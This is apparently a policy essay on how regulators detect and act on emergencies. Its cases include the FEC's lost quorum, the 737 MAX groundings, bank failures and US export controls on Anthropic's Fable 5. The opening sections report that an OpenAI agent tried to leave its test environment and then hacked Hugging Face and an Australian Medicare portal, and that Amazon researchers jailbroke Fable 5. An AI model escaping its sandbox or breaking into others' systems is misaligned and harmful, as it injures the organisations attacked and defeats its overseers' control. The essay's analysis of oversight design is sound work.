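For up to 55 days OpenAI did not know what its model had done, and for at least 29 more it knew but did not tell the agency. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have required OpenAI to tell the agency by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. SB 53's 15-day limit would have saved 14 days if it had applied, but the breach probably did not meet the law's definition of a reportable incident, and the report would have gone to California. The American Act of 2022 would not have helped even if in force in Australia, because it requires the victim to report, and the victim had noticed nothing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would also examine why its systems had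 missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The longer part of the delay would have remained. Under a duty to check within a week what agents had done, and then to report within 72 hours, Services Australia would have received the report by day 10.

OpenAI says it took 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A law can remove this excuse by requiring a short first notice and letting the company send details later, as the American cyber rule would. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had treated the breach as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly, according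 to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*. OpenAI had at least one chance to do so when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email.

The email went to an inbox where the public reports security flaws. Staff checked it once a day, so the message waited almost 36 hours. The flaw was still there when they tested for it, so anyone else could have used it in the meantime. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that attackers now exploit a newly found flaw within about 10 hours. A reporting law should therefore name an office that answers at any hour and can alert the rest of the government.

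A legal duty alone does not ensure that an agency reports a danger promptly. Services Australia must notify the privacy regulator when a data breach is likely to cause people serious harm. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports an audit of 165 such notifications over seven years. The agency sent 117 of them at least 50 days after it became aware of the breach.

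### Nine days in July

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because of another breach in July, when its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The dates below come mostly from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, relayed in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*. OpenAI said the account contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

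| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 July | An agent first tries to leave its test environment |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent system has hacked it |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI employees find evidence of the escape in the company's logs |
| About 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face first discuss the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its agent was responsible |

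A 72-hour deadline would have changed almost nothing here. If OpenAI found the evidence on 18 July, it would have had until 21 July to report, but it had already told the FBI and Hugging Face by about 20 July. Hugging Face went public three days after the attack ended. A duty to report privately to a public body might have saved a few days, because the body could have asked every major developer to search its logs immediately, instead of waiting for one to recognise its own agent in a blog post.

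A duty to report near misses could have done more, since the agent apparently tried to escape two days before the attack began. But OpenAI would have had to notice the attempt. Four people familiar with its training told Reuters that the company often runs many evaluations at once, and that staff sometimes struggle to monitor the resulting data.

Hugging Face's announcement also shortened the Medicare delay. It led OpenAI to its own agents, and OpenAI then searched what it described as billions of earlier runs for other victims. If Hugging Face had not noticed its breach and spoken up, Services Australia might have waited much longer to learn of its own. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in these research environments. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company also says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare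 breach and alerted staff to review it urgently. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed this.

Australia plans to legislate in 2027. Companies will have to report at once when a model goes rogue, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The official review advised the government only to "consider" mandatory reports with a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the review also suggested protecting people who disclose incidents and near misses, similar to an existing Australian rule that limits how the government may use what companies tell it about cyberattacks. Pilots have had comparable protection since the 1970s.

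The government is also considering a duty to maintain security controls at every stage of a model's development. If that duty included promptly checking what agents did during training, it would address the delay at OpenAI, which had nothing to report for 55 days because it had not yet checked.

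## Setting the rule for deciding

A timely warning is useless if the people who receive it can't agree whether to act. A public body needs to settle in advance how likely a harm must be before it acts and whose agreement it needs.

### How likely the harm has to be

Suppose an action costs *C* and would avert a loss of *L*, which would otherwise occur with probability *p*. The expected loss from doing nothing is *p* × *L*, so acting is cheaper when *p* × *L* exceeds *C*, or when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. If halting a product costs 1 and would avert a loss of 50, the body should halt it when the probability of harm is above 1/50, or 2 percent. At a probability of 10 percent, nine out of ten halts would be unnecessary, but the halts together would avert losses worth five times their cost.

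The rule assumes that the halt prevents the whole loss, that it costs the same whether or not the danger is real, and that officials can measure both amounts on one scale. It also assumes that officials care only about the average result and must decide now. If a halt prevents only half the loss, perhaps because copies of the product are already circulating, the threshold doubles to 4 percent. A government that is especially afraid of very large or irreversible losses would choose a lower threshold.

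Officials can often wait for better evidence. Suppose a product has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a week of testing would show whether it is. Waiting for the result avoids an expected loss of 0.9 from halting a harmless product. But a dangerous product may do its harm during that week. If the chance that it does is *q*, waiting adds an expected loss of 0.1 × *q* × 50, or 5*q*, so it is better than a permanent halt only if *q* is below about 18 percent. Halting the product only during the week of testing may be better than either. If a year-long halt causes a loss of 1, a week-long halt causes a loss of about 0.02, which is worth accepting if *q* is above 0.4 percent.

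Legal standards of evidence can set a very different threshold. A body that must show that harm is more likely than not can act only when the probability of harm is above 50 percent, which is 25 times the threshold in the example. Officials may also have a personal threshold, since they will soon hear from the manufacturer if they halt a harmless product but may never be blamed for letting a dangerous one through. If officials write down their estimates of *p*, *C* and *L* before they decide, a supervisor can at least see which threshold they used.

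### One objection or two

Anyone who reviews products will miss some dangerous ones and flag some safe ones. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) showed in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that the way an organisation combines its members' judgments affects which of these mistakes it makes more often. Suppose each reviewer flags 80 percent of dangerous products and 10 percent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

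| Rule for stopping a product | Dangerous products stopped | Safe products stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 10% |
| Two reviewers must both agree | 64% | 1% |
| Either of two reviewers is enough | 96% | 19% |
| Two of three reviewers must agree | 90% | 3% |

Whether the body requires objections from both reviewers or from either one matters only when they disagree. If one product in 100 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 products the reviewers will disagree about 32 dangerous ones and 1,782 safe ones. A disputed product therefore has a 1.8 percent chance of being dangerous, just below the 2 percent threshold, so the body should let disputed products through and stop a product only when both reviewers object. If one product in 50 is dangerous, the chance rises to 3.5 percent, and one objection should be enough to stop a product. With these figures, the better rule changes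 when about one product in 88 is dangerous.

A two-of-three majority of reviewers makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) counts members' time as one of the drawbacks of committees. The gains also shrink if the reviewers are not independent, and a second reviewer who always agrees with the first adds nothing. Two people who read the same misleading file from the manufacturer will tend to make the same mistake.

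A drafter can choose the wrong rule by accident. If a law requires two signatures to *release* a product, either signatory can stop the release by refusing to sign. Requiring two signatures to *stop* the product would instead let either signatory allow its release.

### Seventy agreements in Oakland

Many public decisions need far more than two people to agree. In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a federal programme that in 1966 promised $23 million to create jobs in Oakland, California. Three years later it had spent about $3 million. Hardly anyone had opposed it, but Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements it needed.

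If a decision requires 70 independent agreements and each has a 99 percent chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all of them is 0.99 to the power 70, or about 49 percent. At 95 percent each, it is about 3 percent. For a 90 percent chance of overall success, each agreement would need a chance of about 99.85 percent.

Many government programmes succeed, though by this reasoning almost none should. The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that officials ask again after a refusal. If the second request also has a 95 percent chance, each agreement becomes 99.75 percent likely, and the chance of getting all 70 rises from 3 percent to 84 percent. Officials can also bundle the agreements into packages. Ten packages with a 95 percent chance each would all succeed about 60 percent of the time. Early supporters may also bring in others, so the chances aren't independent.

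Alexander (1989) added in *Improbable Implementation* that the Oakland probabilities had no empirical basis and that the result depended on the model's assumptions. The figures therefore can't predict how often an agency will succeed, but they do show why requiring many sign-offs is risky even when each person is likely to approve.

Bowen's answer also helps less in an emergency, because persistence takes time. If officials need 70 agreements one after another and each takes two days, they need 140 days even if nobody refuses. If each request has a 95 percent chance of success, they should also expect three or four refusals, and asking again after each one adds to the delay.

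### How far apart the vetoes are

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term *veto player* for a person or group that can block a decision. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argued that the number of veto players matters less than how much they disagree.

Imagine a scale of strictness from 0 to 100, with the current rule at 20. Three officials, whose ideal rules are at 40, 60 and 80, must all approve any change, and each accepts anything closer to their ideal than the current rule. The official at 40 will accept a rule of up to 60, and the other two will accept anything between 20 and 60, so the three can agree on a rule as strict as 60. Removing the official at 60 would change nothing, since that official accepts every change the one at 40 accepts. But adding a fourth official whose ideal is 22 would prevent any rule above 24, and adding one whose ideal is 10 would block every increase.

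A reformer who wants faster decisions should therefore look for the veto holder whose views differ most from the others' before trying to reduce the number of vetoes. An industry ministry that has to approve a safety agency's orders may cause more delay than three safety offices that broadly agree. International bodies that decide by consensus have the same problem on a larger scale, since even the most reluctant state has a veto.

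A veto keeps the default in place. It protects the manufacturer if a product stays on sale until everyone agrees to stop it, but it protects the public if a temporary halt stays in force until everyone agrees to lift it.

### A commission that cannot meet

A commission deliberately makes its members veto players. Congress created the US Federal Election Commission (FEC) in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, to enforce campaign finance law. It has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Perkins Coie's *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum* (2026) explains that most of its core functions need four votes, so neither party alone can punish the other's candidates.

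The drawback is that a tie ends a case. In February 2021 the commission considered a $130,000 payment made to Stormy Daniels, an adult-film actress, shortly before the 2016 election. Its lawyers recommended investigating whether the payment broke campaign law. Two commissioners voted in favour and two against, while one stayed out of the case and one was absent, so the commission closed it.

This may be acceptable in election law, where a party in power could do great damage by investigating its opponents. In terms of the *C*/*L* rule, wrongful action is unusually harmful there. For a body that has to stop a dangerous product, failing to act does more harm than acting wrongly, so copying the FEC's rule simply because it looks fair would be a mistake.

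Vacancies make the rule even stricter, because it still requires four votes. The table assumes each member has an independent 80 percent chance of supporting a particular action.

| Members in office | Chance of action if four votes are required | Chance if a majority of those in office is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 74% | 94% |
| 4 | 41% | 82% |
| 3 | 0% | 90% |

A body can't act without a *quorum*, the smallest number of members who must take part for a vote to be valid. The FEC needs four members for a quorum, and lost it on 3 July 2020, when a resignation left three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission*, the White House had announced one replacement a week earlier, but the Senate didn't receive the nomination until September. The Senate confirmed three new members in December, 159 days after the resignation.

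The latest gap is much longer. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reports that one Republican commissioner left in January 2025 to work for the vice president, and that President Trump removed the Democratic chair weeks later. Another Republican's resignation at the end of April left three members, and a third Republican resigned that October. By early December 2026 the commission had lacked a quorum for 19 months, its longest such period in half a century, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026).

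The FEC's staff still publish candidates' financial reports and accept complaints, but nobody can open an investigation, impose a fine or write a rule. CBS News found that the commission closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties in the year before it lost its quorum, and none since. Its backlog grew from 154 to 307 cases in a year. When a political group sued over the delay in handling its complaint, the commission filed its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026) with the court. In July 2026 two members of Congress asked the commission to help keep AI chatbots from giving voters false information about the midterm elections. One of the remaining commissioners replied that the agency could not proceed, and she had to sign as an individual because two commissioners can't speak for it.

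Ninety-five old cases are also close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties in court, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, which relays a report in The Independent. Once a case passes that limit, the vacancy has much the same effect as a vote to let the accused off.

Trump nominated two Republicans to the FEC on 11 February 2026. NOTUS calculated that the Senate had taken a median of 91 days to confirm FEC nominees over the past 25 years. At that pace, it would have confirmed these two in mid-May, but by early October it had not held a hearing. If it confirms both, the commission will have exactly four members, and any one of them will be able to block an investigation by voting no or being absent.

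A president who can dismiss commissioners can disable a commission without asking Congress. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down legal protections against such dismissals. The following month Trump fired two members of the Election Assistance Commission, which oversees the testing of voting machines. The Spokesman-Review's *After Thursday night firings, election commission has no members* reports that the only other member then resigned.

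### One administrator and the 737 MAX

The FAA has a single administrator, so it can't lose a quorum or tie. But it can still be slow, as it was after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused the aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. In early November the FAA sent pilots an emergency directive on how to respond, and Boeing began to redesign the software.

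In December FAA engineers estimated that the aircraft would have more than 15 further fatal crashes, killing over 2,900 people, if nobody repaired the software, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic majority prepared. The estimate covered an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years. A review board in Seattle considered it on 11 December. Boeing was due to finish the repair by July 2019, and the FAA allowed the aircraft to keep flying in the meantime.

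The committee divides 15 crashes by 30 years to get one crash every two years. But the fleet in early 2019 was less than a tenth of its expected size, so the near-term risk based on the FAA's figures was much smaller. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, the estimate is equivalent to about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Around 400 aircraft flying until July would total about 230 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash before the repair was 2.4 percent. At around 190 deaths per crash and $10 million per life, roughly the value US transport officials used at the time, the expected loss was about $46 million, or $550 per aircraft per day. Leasing one of these aircraft cost an airline more than $10,000 a day.

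On the FAA's estimate, then, a grounding would have failed the *C*/*L* test. But the calculation leaves out the damage that a second crash would do to airlines, Boeing and public trust, which proved far greater than the value of the lives. Cheaper measures, such as explaining the software to pilots or giving them simulator training, would also have had a lower threshold.

The weakest part of the estimate was the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react in four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

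The estimate also doesn't seem to have reached the people who could ground the aircraft. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee he was not familiar with its details. The FAA would not say which senior officials had known about it. In February 2019 Bahrami and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off".

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

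| March 2019 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounds its 96 aircraft, about a quarter of the world's fleet. The FAA says it has no data on which to act. |
| 12 March | Britain and then the European Union ground the aircraft. That evening the FAA says it still has no basis for doing so. |
| 13 March | Canada grounds the aircraft, and the United States follows at 3 p.m. |

The FAA had received preliminary flight data on 11 March, but the raw data lacked the detail needed to compare it with the Lion Air flight, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed Bahrami the paths of the two flights side by side, along with physical evidence from the crash site. He went straight to Dan Elwell, the acting administrator, and told him they needed to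 ground the fleet. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records the emergency order that day. A single administrator could decide within hours, but only after his staff had the kind of proof they were used to.

Some engineers in Seattle had wanted to ground the aircraft sooner. The Independent reports that one made a preliminary estimate that, according to an FAA official, suggested a 25 percent chance of another crash within 60 days. Managers never reviewed the estimate because it lacked detailed flight data. If it referred to the whole fleet, it implied a risk nearly forty times December's estimate and an expected loss of more than $20,000 per aircraft per day. Grounding would then probably have passed the *C*/*L* test. CNN (2023) reports that the inspector general found the decision to wait consistent with the FAA's usual process but called that process outdated.

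China, Britain and the European Union had no better data than the FAA. They acted because the two crashes were similar, and they accepted that they might be wrong. China was also in a trade dispute with the United States, which may have made it easier to ground an American aircraft. The delay before the second crash mattered more than the order in which regulators acted after it, though that order has attracted a great deal of attention. The second crash came 89 days after the Seattle board's review and killed 157 people. By the engineer's estimate, flying for three more days carried about a 1.4 percent risk of another crash.

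The FAA reacted faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX in flight. One Mile at a Time quotes its administrator's later statement that the agency had grounded the aircraft "within hours". The hole in the fuselage was obvious, and inspectors could check each aircraft for the fault, so a temporary grounding was easier to justify and cheaper. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and approved an inspection procedure on 24 January, less than three weeks after the accident (FAA, 2024).

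Less visible faults may still be a problem. In 2023 birds struck the engines of two 737 MAX aircraft and set off a safety device that can let smoke into the cockpit. Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 Max Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026) reports that the inspector general found the FAA had largely followed its policies, but its review board had not fully resolved several concerns accident investigators raised.

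### Votes, deputies and triggers

A body can use different voting rules for a short halt and a permanent ban. It could let either of two reviewers impose a two-week halt, then have a full board look at new test results. With the reviewers from the earlier example, the first step would stop 96 percent of dangerous products and 19 percent of safe ones. Suppose the board then confirms the halt for 95 percent of the dangerous products that were stopped and 5 percent of the safe ones. The halt would continue for 91 percent of all dangerous products and 1 percent of all safe ones, a far better result than requiring both reviewers to agree at the start. The drawback is that 19 percent of safe products lose two weeks. The statute should also specify what happens if the board ties. If the harm could be irreversible, a tie could extend the halt once, for a fixed period, so that the board has to vote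 again.

A quorum should fall as members leave, down to a reasonable minimum. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has five seats and normally needs three members for a vote, but two are enough if only three are in office. If only two are left, they can continue for six months, which gives the president and the Senate time to fill a seat without letting two people make rules indefinitely. The number of votes needed should fall too, since a lower quorum would do little for a commission that still needs four votes to act. Letting members stay until their successors arrive is also useful. Members of the Federal Election Commission may already do this, but the commission still lost its quorum because members resigned or the president removed them.

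Deputies matter more for a commission than for an administrator. US law generally lets an acting official fill a vacant post at the head of an agency. Elwell was the FAA's acting administrator when he grounded the 737 MAX, and the agency had been without a confirmed administrator for more than a year. The same law doesn't provide acting members for independent commissions. A commission can try to delegate its powers before it runs short of members, but the statute must clearly permit this. The National Labor Relations Board delegated its powers at the end of 2007, and its last two members went on to decide nearly 600 cases. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that two members had no authority to decide them. The safest course is to name the staff member who may issue a short halt when there is no quorum, and to say how long the halt can last.

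A trigger can ensure that a serious warning reaches someone with the power to act. Bank regulators, for example, must intervene when a bank's capital falls below set levels. For a product, the law could require staff to send the head of the agency any risk estimate above a certain figure. The head would then have 48 hours to halt the product or sign a public explanation for leaving it on sale. Such a rule would have sent the crash estimate to the FAA's acting administrator in December 2018. He might still have let the aircraft fly, but he would have had to defend the assumption about pilots.

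Staff can keep an estimate below the trigger by choosing favourable assumptions, so at least one trigger should depend on something outsiders can observe. For example, a trigger of one unexplained fatal crash in an aircraft model's first two years of service would have required a decision straight after the Lion Air crash, which happened 17 months after the 737 MAX began carrying passengers. An AI regulator could set the trigger as an AI agent's unauthorised entry into another organisation's computers. Some of these events will turn out to be harmless, and if they happen every week, officials may start signing explanations without reading the evidence. The body would then need a narrower trigger or more staff to investigate.

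## Preparing, issuing and ending emergency orders

An *emergency order* is a binding instruction that takes effect before the usual hearing or consultation. A reviewer issues one when she halts a product for two weeks on her own judgment. American courts accept such orders when waiting would be dangerous. In 1906 Chicago's health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold-storage company, saying the meat had gone bad. The company refused and wanted a hearing first, so the inspectors stopped all deliveries to its warehouse. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court ruled that the city could destroy the poultry at once, because the owner could sue later and win damages if the meat had been sound.

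Besides the legal basis, whoever drafts an emergency power must decide who may sign the order, how much notice the company gets, when the order lapses, who reviews it, and who bears the loss if it proves unnecessary. Notice usually helps a company comply, but a bank's customers would rush to withdraw their money if they heard it was about to close. Most orders against dangerous products come without compensation, which is expensive but can encourage early warnings. The US Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers for birds it kills to stop avian flu, but not for birds that have already died, which gives farmers good reason to report a suspected outbreak quickly.

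### From Friday evening to Monday morning

Few American agencies have as much practice with emergency action as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures each customer's deposits at a bank up to $250,000. It handled 465 bank failures from 2008 to 2012.

The FDIC normally starts preparing about three months before a bank closes, when a supervisor warns it that the bank is likely to fail. FDIC staff value the bank's loans, work out which deposits are insured, and let other banks examine the books under confidentiality agreements. Those banks then bid to take over the deposits and some or all of the loans. Since 1991 the FDIC has generally had to choose the option that costs its insurance fund least.

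On the chosen Friday, usually after the branches shut for the day, the authority that licensed the bank, either a state regulator or the federal Comptroller of the Currency, closes it. That authority appoints the FDIC as *receiver*, which puts the FDIC in charge of everything the bank owns and owes. A team that has quietly come to town goes in, secures the records and balances the accounts over the weekend. By Monday the branches reopen under the buyer's name, and customers can keep using their cards and cheques. If there is no buyer, the FDIC can pay out the insured deposits or run the business temporarily as a *bridge bank*.

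A nationally licensed bank has 30 days to ask a court to remove the receiver, but courts generally may not interrupt the FDIC's work in the meantime. Shareholders are last in line for the proceeds from the bank's assets and usually get nothing. The owners of Golden Pacific, a New York bank that the Comptroller closed in 1985, argued that the government had taken their property and owed them compensation. An appeals court rejected the claim in 1994, partly because people who buy into such a heavily regulated business know that the government may seize it.

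In practice, nobody can undo a bank's closure once another bank has its deposits, so the FDIC's methods are little help with ending an emergency order, though they are a good guide to preparing one.

### Capital ratios as triggers

In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover. The delay added to the cost to taxpayers, which reached about $124 billion. Congress responded with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991, which requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. The table uses the simplest capital ratio, which is capital as a share of total assets.

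| Capital ratio | Category | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | Well capitalised | No special limits |
| 4% to 5% | Adequately capitalised | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Below 4% | Undercapitalised | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, and may not grow freely or pay dividends |
| Below 3% | Significantly undercapitalised | The regulator must go further, for example by making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
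| 2% or less, on a stricter measure | Critically undercapitalised | The regulator must normally appoint a receiver or similar official within 90 days |

The last step is meant to close a bank while it still has some capital, so that the insurance fund loses little. This worked poorly in the financial crisis of 2008. In a 2011 review, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that failed banks that had passed through the lower categories cost the fund about as much, relative to their assets, as those that had not.

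A bank's capital is an accounting figure that falls only when the bank admits its loans have gone bad, and a bank in trouble has an incentive to delay doing so. In May 2008 the California lender IndyMac received $18 million from its parent company, and a senior regulator let it record the money as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept the bank in the "well capitalised" category. IndyMac failed that July, and the FDIC lost more than $10 billion.

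### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank was also well capitalised when it failed. At the end of 2022 it had assets of about $209 billion and a capital ratio of around 8 percent. But it had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value as rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank leave such losses out of its capital if it intends to hold the bonds until they are repaid. Silicon Valley Bank left out about $15 billion of losses, and its parent company's equity was only $16 billion. Subtracting the losses from that equity leaves about $1 billion, or half of 1 percent of the remaining assets, well under the 2 percent trigger. This calculation is crude because it ignores tax and the value of the bank's cheap deposits, but depositors could make it too.

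On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and by that night the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning, during business hours. The 90 days that the 1991 Act allows after the last trigger would have been useless against a run this fast.

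About 94 percent of the deposits were above the insurance limit, and many of the customers who held them were young companies that had to pay their staff. Under the least-cost rule, the FDIC could not simply promise to repay these customers in full. It looked for a buyer over the weekend and found no acceptable bid.

The 1991 Act has a *systemic-risk exception* for such cases. The FDIC may ignore the least-cost rule if following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and breaking it would reduce that harm. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception in writing, and the Treasury Secretary must then approve it after consulting the president. The FDIC's board had five members at the time and needed four votes, so two directors could have blocked the rescue. Both boards voted unanimously for the exception on Sunday.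 That evening, about 55 hours after the closure, the government announced that all depositors would have their money on Monday, as would those at Signature Bank in New York, which had just closed.

Any of these parties could have blocked the decision, but they agreed within a weekend because the statute already specified who had to agree and on what question, and because they feared the same thing. After such a decision, the Act requires the Treasury to notify Congress in writing within three days, the Government Accountability Office to review the decision, and the FDIC to recover the cost from the banking industry. In November 2023 the FDIC set out to collect $16.3 billion.

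Critics of the rescue still argue that other large depositors may now take less care in choosing a bank because they expect the same treatment. The ten largest accounts at Silicon Valley Bank held $13.3 billion between them. A better trigger would not have been enough to prevent the failure, because supervisors already had discretionary powers and did not need to wait for a capital ratio to trigger action. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, and that supervisors had been too slow to force it to fix them.

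### Less than five hours to withdraw a model

The US government moved even faster against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but with much less preparation. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. Both products use the same underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards that block many hacking-related requests, and released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

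| June 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m., and both models are offline by 10 p.m. |
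| 26 June | The department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls, and access returns the next day |

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers who found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, while testing Fable 5. Amazon told Anthropic about it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On Friday 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source close to Anthropic said that the deadline was 90 minutes and that nobody had previously told the company the government considered Fable a threat to national security.

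Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter prohibiting Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a licence. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It would last "until further notice", according to News Times (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report on the letter. Because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, it blocked access for all users.

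### What the government and the company say

Lutnick's letter cited laws on technology that a foreign military's intelligence service could use, but did not explain why these two models needed restricting. Officials gave reasons to journalists, mostly anonymously. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that day that, according to one official, the claimed jailbreak had alarmed the administration. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

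Officials also had older reasons for distrust. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had objected to a South Korean telecommunications company on the list of Mythos users because they suspected it of ties to China. By that account, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable was released. A separate report said that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that this report relied on a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with the company.

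In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's AI testing centre. It is still unclear what that evaluation found.

Anthropic had a stake in the dispute, since it was losing sales and had filed to list its shares. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so suspending models on this basis would stop all new releases of advanced models. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)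 reports that Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. An administration official replied in the article that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Both statements could be true, since Anthropic had said at the launch that its safeguards were not perfect.

The most important claim in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is that several less capable models could find the same flaws Fable found in Amazon's test. In the one case where Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, all eight of the other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to protect anyone from what Amazon had found. But the comparison covers only the examples in Amazon's report, and officials could reasonably have worried that the same technique would work on harder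 targets, where Fable's underlying model is far ahead of the others. Anthropic says nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, which is somewhat reassuring.

The order also matched the danger poorly. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as well as a foreign criminal can, but the letter would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans.

### Export law and a chatbot's answers

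Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*, which BIS can send to a company to tell it privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The letters take effect immediately, without public comment. Kessler told the committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, did not have to agree. The 2018 export control statute also exempts these decisions from the usual federal law on suing agencies, so a challenger mostly has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

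Whether it exceeded them depends largely on what counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, or its source code. BIS had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

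The government has two possible replies. A foreign company can collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a practice called *distillation*, so access to the model may give away some of the technology. Rozenshtein also thinks some answers could themselves count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use hacking tools. He finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The *Harvard Law Review* essay is more doubtful about distillation. The rules don't treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program as a release of the source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

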